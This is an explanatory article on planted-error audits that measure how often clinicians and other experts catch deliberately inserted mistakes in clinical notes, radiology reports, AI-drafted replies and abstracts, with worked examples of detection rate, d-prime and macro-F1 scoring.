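# Planted-error audits of expert raters in medicine, law and science

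## What is a planted-error audit, and how is it scored?

A planted-error audit tests how well people who check professional texts catch mistakes. Investigators take a text they have good reason to think is sound, add a mistake, give it to a doctor, lawyer or scientist to judge, and record whether the reader notices the mistake. Research groups have run such tests on clinical notes, radiology reports, mathematical solutions and computer code, partly to learn how reliably people can check what AI models write.

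Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) to give a feverish toddler who weighs 12 kilograms. A sound answer gives 180 milligrams. The investigators change that to 1,800 milligrams, leave the rest of the answer alone, including its sensible advice to call a doctor if the fever lasts, and ask a paediatrician to rate it. She catches the error if she marks the answer down because of the dose, and misses it if she calls the answer accurate and helpful. Because the investigators planted the error, there is no dispute about whether the answer contained one. Tenfold errors also happen in practice; *Medication errors*, a paper on mistakes with children and elderly patients, includes the case of a four-month-old baby who received ten times the maximum dose of the drug neostigmine and died of cardiac arrest.

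The wrong dose in the toddler's answer is a *planted error*, meaning that the investigators know where it is and what is wrong with it. A *natural error* is one that the author or AI model made without anyone intending it. Natural errors are the ones that hurt people, but they are hard to test on directly because nobody knows how many there are. If a doctor reads fifty chatbot answers and reports three mistakes, the answers may contain three mistakes or thirty. A panel of colleagues could check the answers again, but they would probably miss some of the same mistakes, and their total would still include only what doctors notice.

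Natural errors that somebody has already caught tend to be the easy ones, so collecting them does not solve this problem. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, tested how well contractors and AI models find bugs in code written by the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Some of the bugs were natural ones that an earlier reviewer had pointed out, and contractors had planted the others. The planted bugs were typically harder for people to spot and on average more severe, and they differed a good deal from the errors that models make by themselves. Planting therefore gives investigators a known total but makes the errors somewhat less realistic. The design alone cannot settle whether a rater's score carries over to natural errors. If it does, investigators could use it to estimate how many of those errors the rater missed.

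Planting errors also reduces the paid time spent reviewing texts that contain no serious mistake. Many ordinary answers contain none, and the contractors in that study took a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code.

### From a sound text to a score

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out a full planted-error audit in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. They drew 200 emergency scan reports at random from a hospital in Guangzhou, and three readers with five to eight years' experience independently checked that the reports contained no errors. Clinical experts then planted 127 errors in 100 of the reports, with at most two in each, and left the other 100 unchanged. Some errors were missing words, such as "fracture" for "no fracture". Others were swaps of left and right, wrong dates or units, or Chinese characters that a typist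 might enter by accident. (One of the hospital's real reports contained an unplanted unit error, giving a liver lesion as 1.2 centimetres across in the findings and 1.2 millimetres in the conclusion.) Twelve radiologists, from residents to senior specialists, each read a set of 100 reports, 50 of them with errors. The investigators counted how many of the set's 64 planted errors each radiologist found.

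The check on the starting texts matters because only planted errors count in the scoring. A careful rater who reports a natural error that the investigators overlooked will appear to have raised a false alarm.

Confirming that the change is an error also takes some work. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,848 clinical texts, a little over half of which contain one planted error each. Four medical students planted the errors in the texts taken from real hospital notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other passages in the same note. The larger group of texts came from medical board exams. To plant an error in these, annotators with medical backgrounds wrote a wrong multiple-choice answer into the patient's story. This is weaker confirmation, because a wrong exam answer is not always a wrong thing to do. In one text, a fifty-year-old woman has heartburn,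 a lump in her throat and mild anaemia, and her doctors run a stool test for hidden blood. The correct exam answer was to send her for an endoscopy. Two doctors took the MEDEC test. One passed this note as correct, and the other objected instead to the lack of follow-up after a cervical biopsy. It is not obvious that either was wrong about the patient.

The audit must also include unaltered texts, since otherwise a rater could get full marks by objecting to everything. Auditors choose how many to include. Shen and colleagues left half their reports unaltered. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) left 20 of 120 unaltered in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, which tested only AI models. The share of texts that contain an error, the *prevalence*, is presumably far higher in both sets than in hospital practice, and this may change how hard people look. Shen and colleagues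 warn that their detection rates do not represent routine practice.

Asking raters to rate an answer is a different test from telling them that it may contain one error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a group of five datasets of worked solutions in which experts have marked the errors, offers some evidence on the effect of such warnings. For the medical set, clinicians judged 319 exam answers by a GPT-4 model from early 2024, whose errors were natural rather than planted. Before the last 170 questions, the investigators told them that the model got only about 20% of this set right. One clinician, a medical resident who judged all 319 answers, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. A pool of other doctors stayed at 54%. A warning may therefore shift some raters but not others, and an audit that does not report its instructions is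 hard to interpret.

### Making the error

Most audits in medicine have an expert edit the text by hand. In the study by Salam and colleagues, a radiology resident planted the errors and board-certified radiologists decided by consensus which to keep, leaving 397 in 100 reports. At OpenAI, contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python wrote an explanation of every bug they planted, as if they had caught it in review. The investigators also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, but it also skewed the collection towards bugs that particular critic was bad at finding, so the detection rate is a poor guide to how people fare with ordinary bugs. Even without this selection, experts can only plant mistakes they think of.

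Having an AI model do the editing is cheaper, but people need to check its work carefully. Recchia and colleagues took 187 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and finance, and asked a GPT-4 model from late 2023 to corrupt one step in each and describe the change. They kept 95 problems after checking the results by hand. Some of the original solutions already contained mistakes, some had too little detail to verify, and in others the model had failed to introduce a reasonable error. Four of the remaining corrupted solutions still reached the correct answer. For a set of graduate-level science questions, the same group hired 20 validators, 17 of them with a relevant PhD. The validators changed 165 of the model's 198 draft errors, often because the draft would not have fooled anyone. Code was easier to check because the researchers could run each corrupted program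 against test cases and confirm that it failed. A current model would probably need less correction, but a person would still have to check its edits.

Another method is to have a model write an entire false answer instead of planting an error in a sound one. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 a patient's question and the correct answer, then asked for a plausible "hallucinated" answer that contradicted a known fact, contradicted itself, or failed to address the question. The resulting errors are less clear-cut than a changed dose. One answer blames pneumonia on cold air and then on dairy products, which gives a rater several chances to notice a problem. Another reads, in full, "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." This is useless as a reply to a question about ear drops and a broken eardrum, but a rater could reasonably find nothing false in it.

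The investigators labeled 538 of the 2,077 answers in MedHalu as containing no falsehood. To check the labels, 30 people with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine judged a sample of 500 answers. Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.83, which would mean that the experts matched the labels on roughly nine answers in ten. That is hard to reconcile with the 59% to 81% accuracy that the paper reports for its experts as raters, and it leaves some doubt about how firmly the errors were confirmed.

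However the errors are introduced, the supposedly clean texts may also contain natural errors, especially if a model wrote them. FindTheFlaws includes 648 programming problems, each with an argument by GPT-4 for the correct verdict on whether a program works. Annotators found flaws in 323 of these arguments, although their conclusions were correct. Recchia and colleagues left those cases out of their main analysis. Anyone who had used them as the error-free texts in an audit would have counted many justified objections as false alarms.

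### Detection, false alarms and discrimination

In a hypothetical audit, two raters each review 40 texts, 20 faulty and 20 sound. Rater A flags 14 of the faulty texts and 2 of the sound ones. Rater B flags 18 of the faulty texts and 12 of the sound ones.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 14/20 = 70% | 18/20 = 90% |
| False alarm rate | 2/20 = 10% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Texts judged correctly | 32/40 = 80% | 26/40 = 65% |
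| d-prime | 1.81 | 1.03 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The *detection rate* is the share of faulty texts, or of errors, that a rater flags. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, psychologists the hit rate, and computer scientists recall. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound texts that the rater flags as wrong. Rater B has a much higher detection rate than rater A. But B flags most of the texts, and 12 of B's 30 objections are mistaken, compared with 2 of A's 16.

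What one would like to know is how well each of them tells faulty texts from sound ones, apart from any general readiness to object. This is *discrimination*, and the usual measure of it, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory. The theory supposes that every text arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. Faulty texts arouse more on average, but both kinds scatter around their average in a bell curve, and the curves overlap. The rater flags whatever exceeds a certain threshold. People move that threshold according to what they stand to gain or lose, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of vision, explains: a doctor who dreads missing an overdose will set it low. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the threshold drops out of it. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the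 formula, one of those that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out for such tasks, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 90% becomes 1.28. For rater A this gives 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.81. For rater B it gives 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03. A rater who flags faulty and sound texts equally often gets zero.

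The same formula allows a fairer comparison of A and B, at equal false-alarm rates. If A flagged 60% of the sound texts, as B does, A would catch about 98% of the faulty ones. If B flagged 10% of the sound texts, as A does, B would catch only about 40%. These figures assume that the two bell curves have the same width, which cannot be checked with an audit of forty texts. The formula also fails when a rater catches all twenty errors, because z is infinite for a detection rate of 100%. A common fix is to add one half to each of the four counts (faulty flagged, faulty passed, sound flagged, sound passed) before calculating the rates.

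In the MEDEC test, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, performed like rater B. It flagged at least 93% of the faulty notes for every type of error, more than either of the two doctors managed on any type, so its detection rates alone would have put it well ahead of them. But it judged only 67% of all notes correctly, against 80% and 72% for the doctors. The figures that Ben Abacha and colleagues report imply that the model flagged about 95% of the faulty notes and about 62% of the sound ones, a d-prime of roughly 1.4.

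Computer science papers often report *macro-F1* instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a rater's flags that are right, and recall, which is the detection rate. A harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays low if either value is low. Macro-F1 is the ordinary average of two F1 scores, one for detecting faulty texts and one for detecting sound texts. Rater A scores 0.78 for faulty texts and 0.82 for sound ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.80. Rater B scores 0.72 and 0.53, which gives 0.63. The two raters would look almost equal on the faulty-text score alone, which is a good reason to include the sound texts.

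Macro-F1 has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the proportion of faulty texts. A rater who flags everything scores 0.33 when half the texts are faulty and 0.43 on a set like MedHalu, where about three quarters are, so scores are not comparable across sets with different proportions. Second, Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the same name. The other formula averages precision and recall over the two classes, then combines the averages. It gives raters A and B 0.81 and 0.67, close to their scores under the first formula, but the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank raters differently.

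### What counts as catching an error

All of these measures need a rule for what counts as a catch, and the choice of rule changes the same rater's result. Under the loosest rule, the rater only has to flag the text. A stricter rule requires the rater to name the right error, and an even stricter one requires the rater to correct it. The doctor who worried about the cervical biopsy gets credit only under the loosest rule.

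Ben Abacha and colleagues scored their two doctors in all three ways. One doctor was right on about 80% of the notes when judging only whether a note contained an error, and about 66% when also required to identify the sentence with the error. On the real hospital notes the drop was much steeper, from 76% to 42%. The other doctor went from 72% to 67%. The doctor who was better at flagging errors scored lower on corrections, 0.45 against 0.71. The correction score measures how closely the wording resembles a reference text, so part of the difference may be style. The lower-scoring doctor wrote longer corrections, and a correct answer can lose points for using a synonym, such as "X-linked" for "Bruton" agammaglobulinemia, two names for one disease.

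Scoring raters on whether they name the error gives better evidence that a check will keep working than scoring them only on whether they reject the flawed work. Recchia and colleagues argue this for AI oversight, because a judge who rejects flawed solutions for the wrong reasons may be relying on a rule of thumb that fails on harder material. Some scoring rules fall between the two. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* tested two AI models on 1,024 radiology reports with one planted error each, and gave separate credit for noticing that something was wrong, for assigning the error to one of four categories, and for doing both.

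The score also depends on whether texts or errors are counted. The reports that Salam and colleagues prepared had a median of four errors. A reader who finds one error out of four scores 100% if the unit is the text and 25% if it is the error. Studies also count false alarms differently. Salam and colleagues did not count suggested improvements, such as giving a kidney stone's size in centimetres to match the rest of the report. Shen and colleagues publish a "false positive report rate" of 16.5% for one AI model. Their set had 100 sound reports, and 16.5% of 100 is not a whole number, so they must have divided by all 200 reports, which makes their rate a different measure from the false alarm rate in the table above.

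An audit can also plant the error in material that raters use for some purpose other than judging the text, such as deciding on a treatment or answering an opponent's brief. Professionals do most of their reading this way. Dudas and Barone (2015), in *Can medical students identify a potentially serious acetaminophen dosing error*, had 340 fourth-year medical students see an actor who played the parent of a toddler. If a student asked about medicines, the actor said she was giving acetaminophen and produced the package, with a dose that amounted to an overdose. Nobody had asked the students to look for mistakes. A miss here can mean that the student saw the dose but didn't recognize the problem, or that the student never learned the dose. Only 234 of the 340 found out that the child was taking the drug at all. The detection rate in this kind of test depends on whether people ask for the information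 as well as whether they check it, so it makes little sense to average it with rates from people who were given the faulty text and told to judge it.

The makers of AI models have their own reason to want these numbers. They train chatbots partly on *preference labels*, records of which of two answers a person judged better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the person overlooked the 1,800 milligrams, the label may favour the dangerous answer. McAleese and colleagues looked for oversights in ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When their AI critic reported a problem, they asked people to check the answer again with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases people found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers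 who had no critique gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but both mean that faulty answers had entered the training data rated as flawless.

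## How often do clinicians catch planted errors when judging the text is their task?

Clinicians who knew their job was to check a text have caught between about a quarter and about 95% of the errors in it. The lowest rate came from trainees judging a chatbot's answers to exam questions, and the highest came from a senior radiologist proofreading scan reports. These tasks are very different, so the gap doesn't measure how much more careful the radiologist was. The errors also differ, and some studies that look like planted-error audits used natural errors that experts had picked out.

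### Errors in clinical notes

The two doctors who took the MEDEC test covered 569 of the 925 notes in its test portion, about half of which contain an error. Doctor 1 correctly judged whether a note contained an error 80% of the time, and Doctor 2 did so 72% of the time. The percentages that Ben Abacha and colleagues published can't all be based on the same number of notes, so the doctors seem to have judged different selections, and some of the gap in their scores may come from differences between the notes.

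These accuracy figures count both errors caught and sound notes correctly passed. The paper also gives the share of errors each doctor caught, by type. If each doctor's selection had the same mix of notes as the whole test portion, we can combine the two sets of figures to estimate roughly how often each doctor objected to a sound note.

| | Faulty notes flagged | Sound notes flagged | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
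| Doctor 1 | 81% | 22% | 1.7 |
| Doctor 2 | 71% | 28% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 63% | 22% | 1.1 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95% | 62% | 1.4 |

Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that doctors still outperform the models, and both doctors did have higher accuracy than every model. But by d-prime, o1-preview falls between the two doctors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does about as well as Doctor 2. Two doctors are also too few to support a general claim.

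The type of error mattered less than one might expect. Doctor 1 flagged 83% of the notes with a wrong diagnosis and 72% of those with a wrong treatment. Doctor 2 did best on wrong drugs, at 82%, and worst on wrong infectious organisms, at 43%. The whole test portion has only 18 notes with a wrong organism, so the 43% is based on only a few notes.

Two of the notes illustrate the task. In one, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The diagnosis in the note is aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, although his doctors heard no murmur. The correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and both doctors supplied it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also flagged the note, but its correction added a murmur to the examination findings, which made the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. In the other note, a four-year-old boy has no detectable antibodies,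 and two of his mother's brothers died after similar infections. That family history points to a disease carried on the X chromosome. Doctor 1 objected to the diagnosis in the note and asked for further evaluation, which would probably have helped the boy. But the correction was still wrong, because Doctor 1 suggested a form of the disease with a different pattern of inheritance.

Later work on MEDEC has focused on language models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5, with three kinds of prompt. Adding ten random worked examples to the prompt helped the models catch more errors but also produced more false alarms. When the researchers instead chose ten examples similar to the note, false alarms fell by about 15%, and the models located 5 to 10% more of the errors.

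Ahmed and colleagues still use the doctors' scores from 2024 as their human baseline, and their comparison is misleading. They compare the best doctor's score for corrections, 0.77, with the best model's, 0.70, but Doctor 2 scored 0.77 on real hospital notes and o1-preview scored 0.70 on texts made from exam questions. On the exam texts, o1-preview was slightly ahead of Doctor 2 (0.70 against 0.68), and on the hospital notes it was well behind (0.69 against 0.77). The exam material is public, so the model may have been trained on some of it.

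The MEDEC correction score deserves some suspicion because it compares wording only where both the system and the answer key offer a correction. It therefore leaves out the errors a checker missed, which are the dangerous ones. This is how a 2024 competition entry described by Ahmed and colleagues could judge only 52% of notes correctly, barely better than chance, yet score 0.78 for its corrections, above either doctor. MEDEC is still in use. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI models, includes it, and *MedGuards* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents and reports its results on the same notes.

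### Errors in radiology reports

Radiology reports suit this kind of audit because radiologists proofread them anyway. Roman Gertz and colleagues at the University Hospital of Cologne planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 X-ray, CT and MRI reports, with at most three errors per report. The errors were omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and others. Six radiologists read the reports: two seniors, two attending physicians and two residents. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), the seniors found 89% of the errors on average, and the attending physicians and residents found 80%. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, found 83%.

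The better of the two seniors found 95%. Since they averaged 89%, the other must have found about 84%, so the gap between the two seniors was slightly larger than the gap between seniors and juniors as groups. With so few readers, we can't conclude much about the value of experience. The word "matches" in the headline is also a little strong. The investigators found no evidence that GPT-4 differed from the radiologists other than the best senior, but with only five other readers they could easily have missed a real difference. The release gives no false alarm rates, so we can't calculate d-prime.

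The Cologne study's comparison between doctors and AI is now out of date, but Shen and colleagues have since followed its design in Guangzhou. A later test of two models, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, suggests that the Cologne rates may depend heavily on which errors Gertz and colleagues planted. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, flagged only 66.5% of the faulty reports, whereas the older GPT-4 had found 83% of the errors in Cologne. The errors in the later test were probably harder, since the newer model is unlikely to have been worse at checking, but the prompts and the counting rule also differed.

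Two radiologists, one of them a resident, wrote those errors to be clinically serious. Depending on the type of scan, GPT-4.1 flagged 72% to 85% of the inappropriate recommendations, such as an urgent CT scan for a patient whose chest X-ray was normal. It flagged only 34% to 48% of the physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. According to the paper, any radiologist would recognise this last error immediately. That may be true, but no radiologist took the test, and the phrase differs by one word from a list of ordinary findings, which people do skim.

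Some of these errors may have been impossible to catch from the text. One altered report places a 12-millimetre lesion in the left frontal lobe instead of the right. A reader can notice this only if another passage mentions the correct side or if the scan is available. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% of the misplaced findings in CT reports but 49% of those in MRI reports, possibly because the MRI reports contained fewer such cross-references. An auditor who plants an error like this should make sure that the rater has some way to find it. Natural errors raise the same problem. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,480 reports whose revision records contain real errors and used them to test models.

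### False answers and false abstracts

A radiologist can find a missing "no" by reading closely. Clinicians have done much worse at spotting false answers that are fluent and consistent, which requires already knowing the relevant facts.

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) covers 142 general practice trainees at four hospitals in China. The investigators had GPT-4o answer and explain all 386 questions of a 2024 exam for mid-level doctors in general medicine. Senior general practitioners checked the results and found 74 wrong answers and 13 right answers with faulty explanations, a combined error rate of about 23%. These errors were natural, but the investigators selected them and mixed them half and half with sound answers.

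The trainees caught a median of 26% of the wrong answers and objected to a median of 14% of the sound ones. The paper reports these results as a median "hit rate" of 86% and a median "false alarm rate" of 74%, because it counts accepting a sound answer as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. The trainees' average d-prime was 0.39. They were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had accepted every answer.

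Two oddities in the data make the exact numbers less certain. Trainees could also answer "uncertain", but the shares of wrong answers caught and missed add up to 100%, so the investigators must have either dropped those replies or counted them as caught or missed. They also excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers", which could mean five perfect scores, the best raters, or five people who ticked "correct" every time, the worst. In either case, excluding five out of 142 would hardly change the median.

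The reason the trainees missed so much is less clear. The investigators blame over-reliance on automated tools and a gap between the trainees' theoretical knowledge and their clinical experience. However, half the trainees were unfamiliar with AI, and about a third had never used it. Many may not have known the right answers, since they were 26 years old on average, only 73 of the 137 in the analysis had passed the Occupational Medical Examination, and the questions came from an exam for more experienced doctors. They did worst on the clinical cases, where GPT-4o was right only 44% of the time by the experts' count. The investigators did not ask the trainees to answer the questions unaided, so the results don't show whether the errors came from misplaced trust or lack of knowledge, which call for different remedies.

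A 2026 experiment in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, summarised by Yesil (2026) in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, tested physicians on deliberately false texts. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery, from four German hospitals, each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Half the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made false claims with plausible explanations. As in MedHalu, a model wrote the false texts in full. The physicians would have acted on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they read and on 23 of the 40 false ones.

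Treated as an audit, this means that they turned down 17 of 40 false abstracts, a detection rate of 43%, and 9 of 40 true ones, a false alarm rate of 23%. So

d′ = z(0.425) − z(0.225) = −0.19 − (−0.76) = 0.57

which is little better than the trainees managed. In practical terms, suppose half of all abstracts are false. Learning that one of these doctors would act on a particular abstract raises the chance that it is true from 50% to 57%. If only one abstract in ten is false, the chance rises from 90% to about 92%. A colleague's willingness to act on a paper would then be almost worthless as a sign that the paper is sound.

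But eighty ratings can't establish even that. The doctors acted on true abstracts 20 percentage points more often than on false ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 40 points. The interval for d-prime runs from about zero, which would mean the doctors could not tell true from false, to 1.15, which would match Doctor 2 on the MEDEC notes. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the ratings as independent, although each doctor supplied four and a sceptical doctor will reject most abstracts, true or false. If all twenty doctors read the same four abstracts, the result for false science rests on only two texts.

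Yesil writes that the physicians could not tell true from false abstracts by the standard criteria, since they gave both kinds similar marks for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88 on average). With forty ratings of each kind, a difference of that size could reflect chance or a weak ability to tell them apart. Yesil also infers that persuasiveness drove the physicians' decisions, because they gave higher marks for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on, but anyone who acts on what they believe would be expected to show the same pattern.

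Declining to act is also an odd measure of whether a clinician caught an error. A trauma surgeon might decline to act on a true abstract because one study isn't enough to change her practice, or on a false one because its treatment is unavailable at her hospital. Asking clinicians whether they would act on a text tests how they use it as much as how they judge it. That makes it closer to trials of AI advice like the one in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, where 44 physicians worked through fictitious cases and some received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors.

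### Wrong doses and prescriptions

Many hospitals require two nurses to check the riskiest drugs before giving them. Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested this practice in a randomised simulation. Pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses looked after a simulated patient and were told to use either a single or a double check. The investigators had planted a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and could have harmed the patient. With a single check, fewer than one in ten caught the wrong dose and about half caught the wrong vial. With a double check, all of them caught the vial but only a third caught the dose. Only about forty pairs took part, so these rates are imprecise, and the benefit of a second check, particularly for the dose, could be due to chance.

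The best recent figures on pharmacists come from natural errors. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, drew 213 outpatient prescriptions at random from a Shanghai hospital. Two supervising pharmacists, with a deputy chief pharmacist to settle disagreements, judged 62 of them inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists with one to two years' experience then each reviewed about half of the prescriptions. Without help, they caught 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions (55%) and objected to 9 of the 151 sound ones (6%), which gives a d-prime of about 1.7. They spent a little over two minutes on each prescription. When they reviewed the same set with alerts from an AI model (Qwen3-14B, with the drugs' package inserts added to its prompt), they caught 61.

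In 51 of the 62 prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis, which can mean a dangerous choice of drug or merely an incomplete diagnosis. Only 11 had a wrong dose, so the 55% is not a rate for wrong doses. The sample contained no serious drug interactions or confirmed contraindications, perhaps the errors people most hope a pharmacist will stop. Because the errors occurred naturally, the total of 62 includes only those that three senior colleagues agreed on.

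### Why the rates differ so much

Catch rates varied partly because some people objected more readily than others. The junior pharmacists caught 55% of the faulty prescriptions and Doctor 1 caught 81% of the faulty notes, but each had a d-prime of about 1.7. Doctor 1 objected more often, including to sound notes. The trainees caught 26% and the emergency physicians 43%, but their d-primes, about 0.4 and 0.6, are too close for such small studies to separate.

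That still leaves a large gap between a d-prime of 1.7 and one of about 0.5, which probably depends mostly on the type of error. Comparisons across studies can't prove this, because the participants and instructions also differ. The nurses provide better evidence, because single checkers in the same simulation caught the wrong vial at least five times as often as the wrong dose. A nurse can catch the wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but to catch the wrong dose she has to calculate the right one from the patient's weight. A false abstract is harder still to catch, because the reader has nothing to compare or recalculate. MEDEC fits this explanation less well. The errors planted in its real hospital notes contradicted other passages, so careful reading should have exposed them. When a catch required identifying the right sentence, Doctor 2 judged 71% of those notes correctly,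 but Doctor 1 judged only 42% correctly.

The effect of the scoring rule is easier to isolate, because Ben Abacha and colleagues applied several rules to the same judgements. If flagging a faulty note counted as a catch, Doctor 1 caught 81% of them and Doctor 2 caught 71%. If the doctor also had to identify the right sentence, both caught about 66%. Nearly a fifth of Doctor 1's catches under the first rule were objections to something other than the planted error.

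The trainees and the emergency physicians only had to accept or reject a text, so nobody knows how often they rejected a flawed text for a mistaken reason. The trainees objected to 14% of the correct answers. If they objected to wrong answers at the same rate for equally mistaken reasons, about half of the 26% they caught would be luck.

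## How often do clinicians notice planted errors while doing other work?

Clinicians usually don't notice planted errors while doing other work. Primary care doctors who were answering patients' messages let through about two thirds of the faulty AI drafts they received, and medical students taking a history from a parent passed over a dangerous overdose about nine times in ten. Intensive care doctors did much better and stopped 83% of unsafe AI recommendations, but the investigators had asked them whether they would stop each one.

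In these studies, clinicians had to treat a patient or send a message, and the error was in material they were given for the task. The results probably resemble practice more closely than proofreading scores do, but they are harder to interpret. A radiologist who proofreads a report and doesn't mark a missing "no" has missed it, but a doctor who sends a patient a reply with the wrong drug name may have missed the error, skipped that paragraph, or seen the error and let it go.

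### Replying to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit drafts replying to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors that the investigators knew about in advance.

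One of these drafts misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two failed to address emergencies. In one case, the patient had signs of a possible blood clot. In the other, a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians from PcMED Project, reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and that the average doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five doctors addressed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

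Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four doctors per faulty draft must have changed something else and left the error in. Those doctors had read enough of the draft to want to improve it.

After the task, 90% of the 20 doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. All but one had sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 17 had both sent an error and said they trusted the AI. Their trust is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and a doctor who hadn't noticed the errors had no reason to distrust the rest. Nearly all the doctors trusted the drafts, so the survey can't show whether more trusting doctors missed more errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, since people tend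 to watch a machine less closely when it is usually right.

The investigators counted an error as missed if the doctor's edits did not remove it, even if the doctor saw the misspelt drug name and left it because the patient would probably understand. A doctor is very unlikely to have left the error in the case of the child with ketoacidosis for a similar reason.

### A parent with a bottle of acetaminophen

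An older simulation is a useful comparison because it involved no AI. In it, 340 medical students met the parent of a 12-kilogram toddler with a runny nose and a cough. Students who asked the right questions learned that the parent had been giving the child two teaspoons of concentrated infant acetaminophen several times a day for five days. Each dose was 1,000 milligrams, roughly six to eight times the proper amount. Dudas and Barone recorded how far the students got.

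| | Students | Share of all 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned that the child was taking acetaminophen | 234 | 69% |
| Established the dose | 161 | 47% |
| Told the parent it was too high | 37 | 11% |
| Wrote the error in their notes | 34 | 10% |

More than half the students never learned the dose, so they could not have caught the error. Of those who did learn it, 124 (77%) said nothing. The bottle was on the counter in front of them, with dosing instructions on the label.

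Most of the students had already taken a course on medication errors in children, but it made no detectable difference. The overdose was noted by 10% of those who had taken the course and 14% of those who hadn't. The encounter was one station in a seven-hour exam that students had to pass to graduate, and they had 15 minutes to question the parent and examine a model ear. Dudas and Barone suspect that some students thought the station was testing diagnosis and paid little attention to a drug that did not explain the child's symptoms.

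### Flawed advice on a diagnosis

In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors registered in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the investigators inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

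The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, cites the trial's published version in NEJM AI and gives the "accuracy" as 76% and 90%. Those figures match the preprint's scores for the leading diagnosis, not its main score, so two accounts of this trial can correctly report different figures.

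Neither score measures how often doctors noticed the planted errors. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final choice and sensible next steps. A doctor who realised that ChatGPT was wrong but couldn't work out the right diagnosis would still lose points, while one who believed the wrong diagnosis could earn points by listing good alternatives. NEJM Clinician also notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the rest never saw the planted errors.

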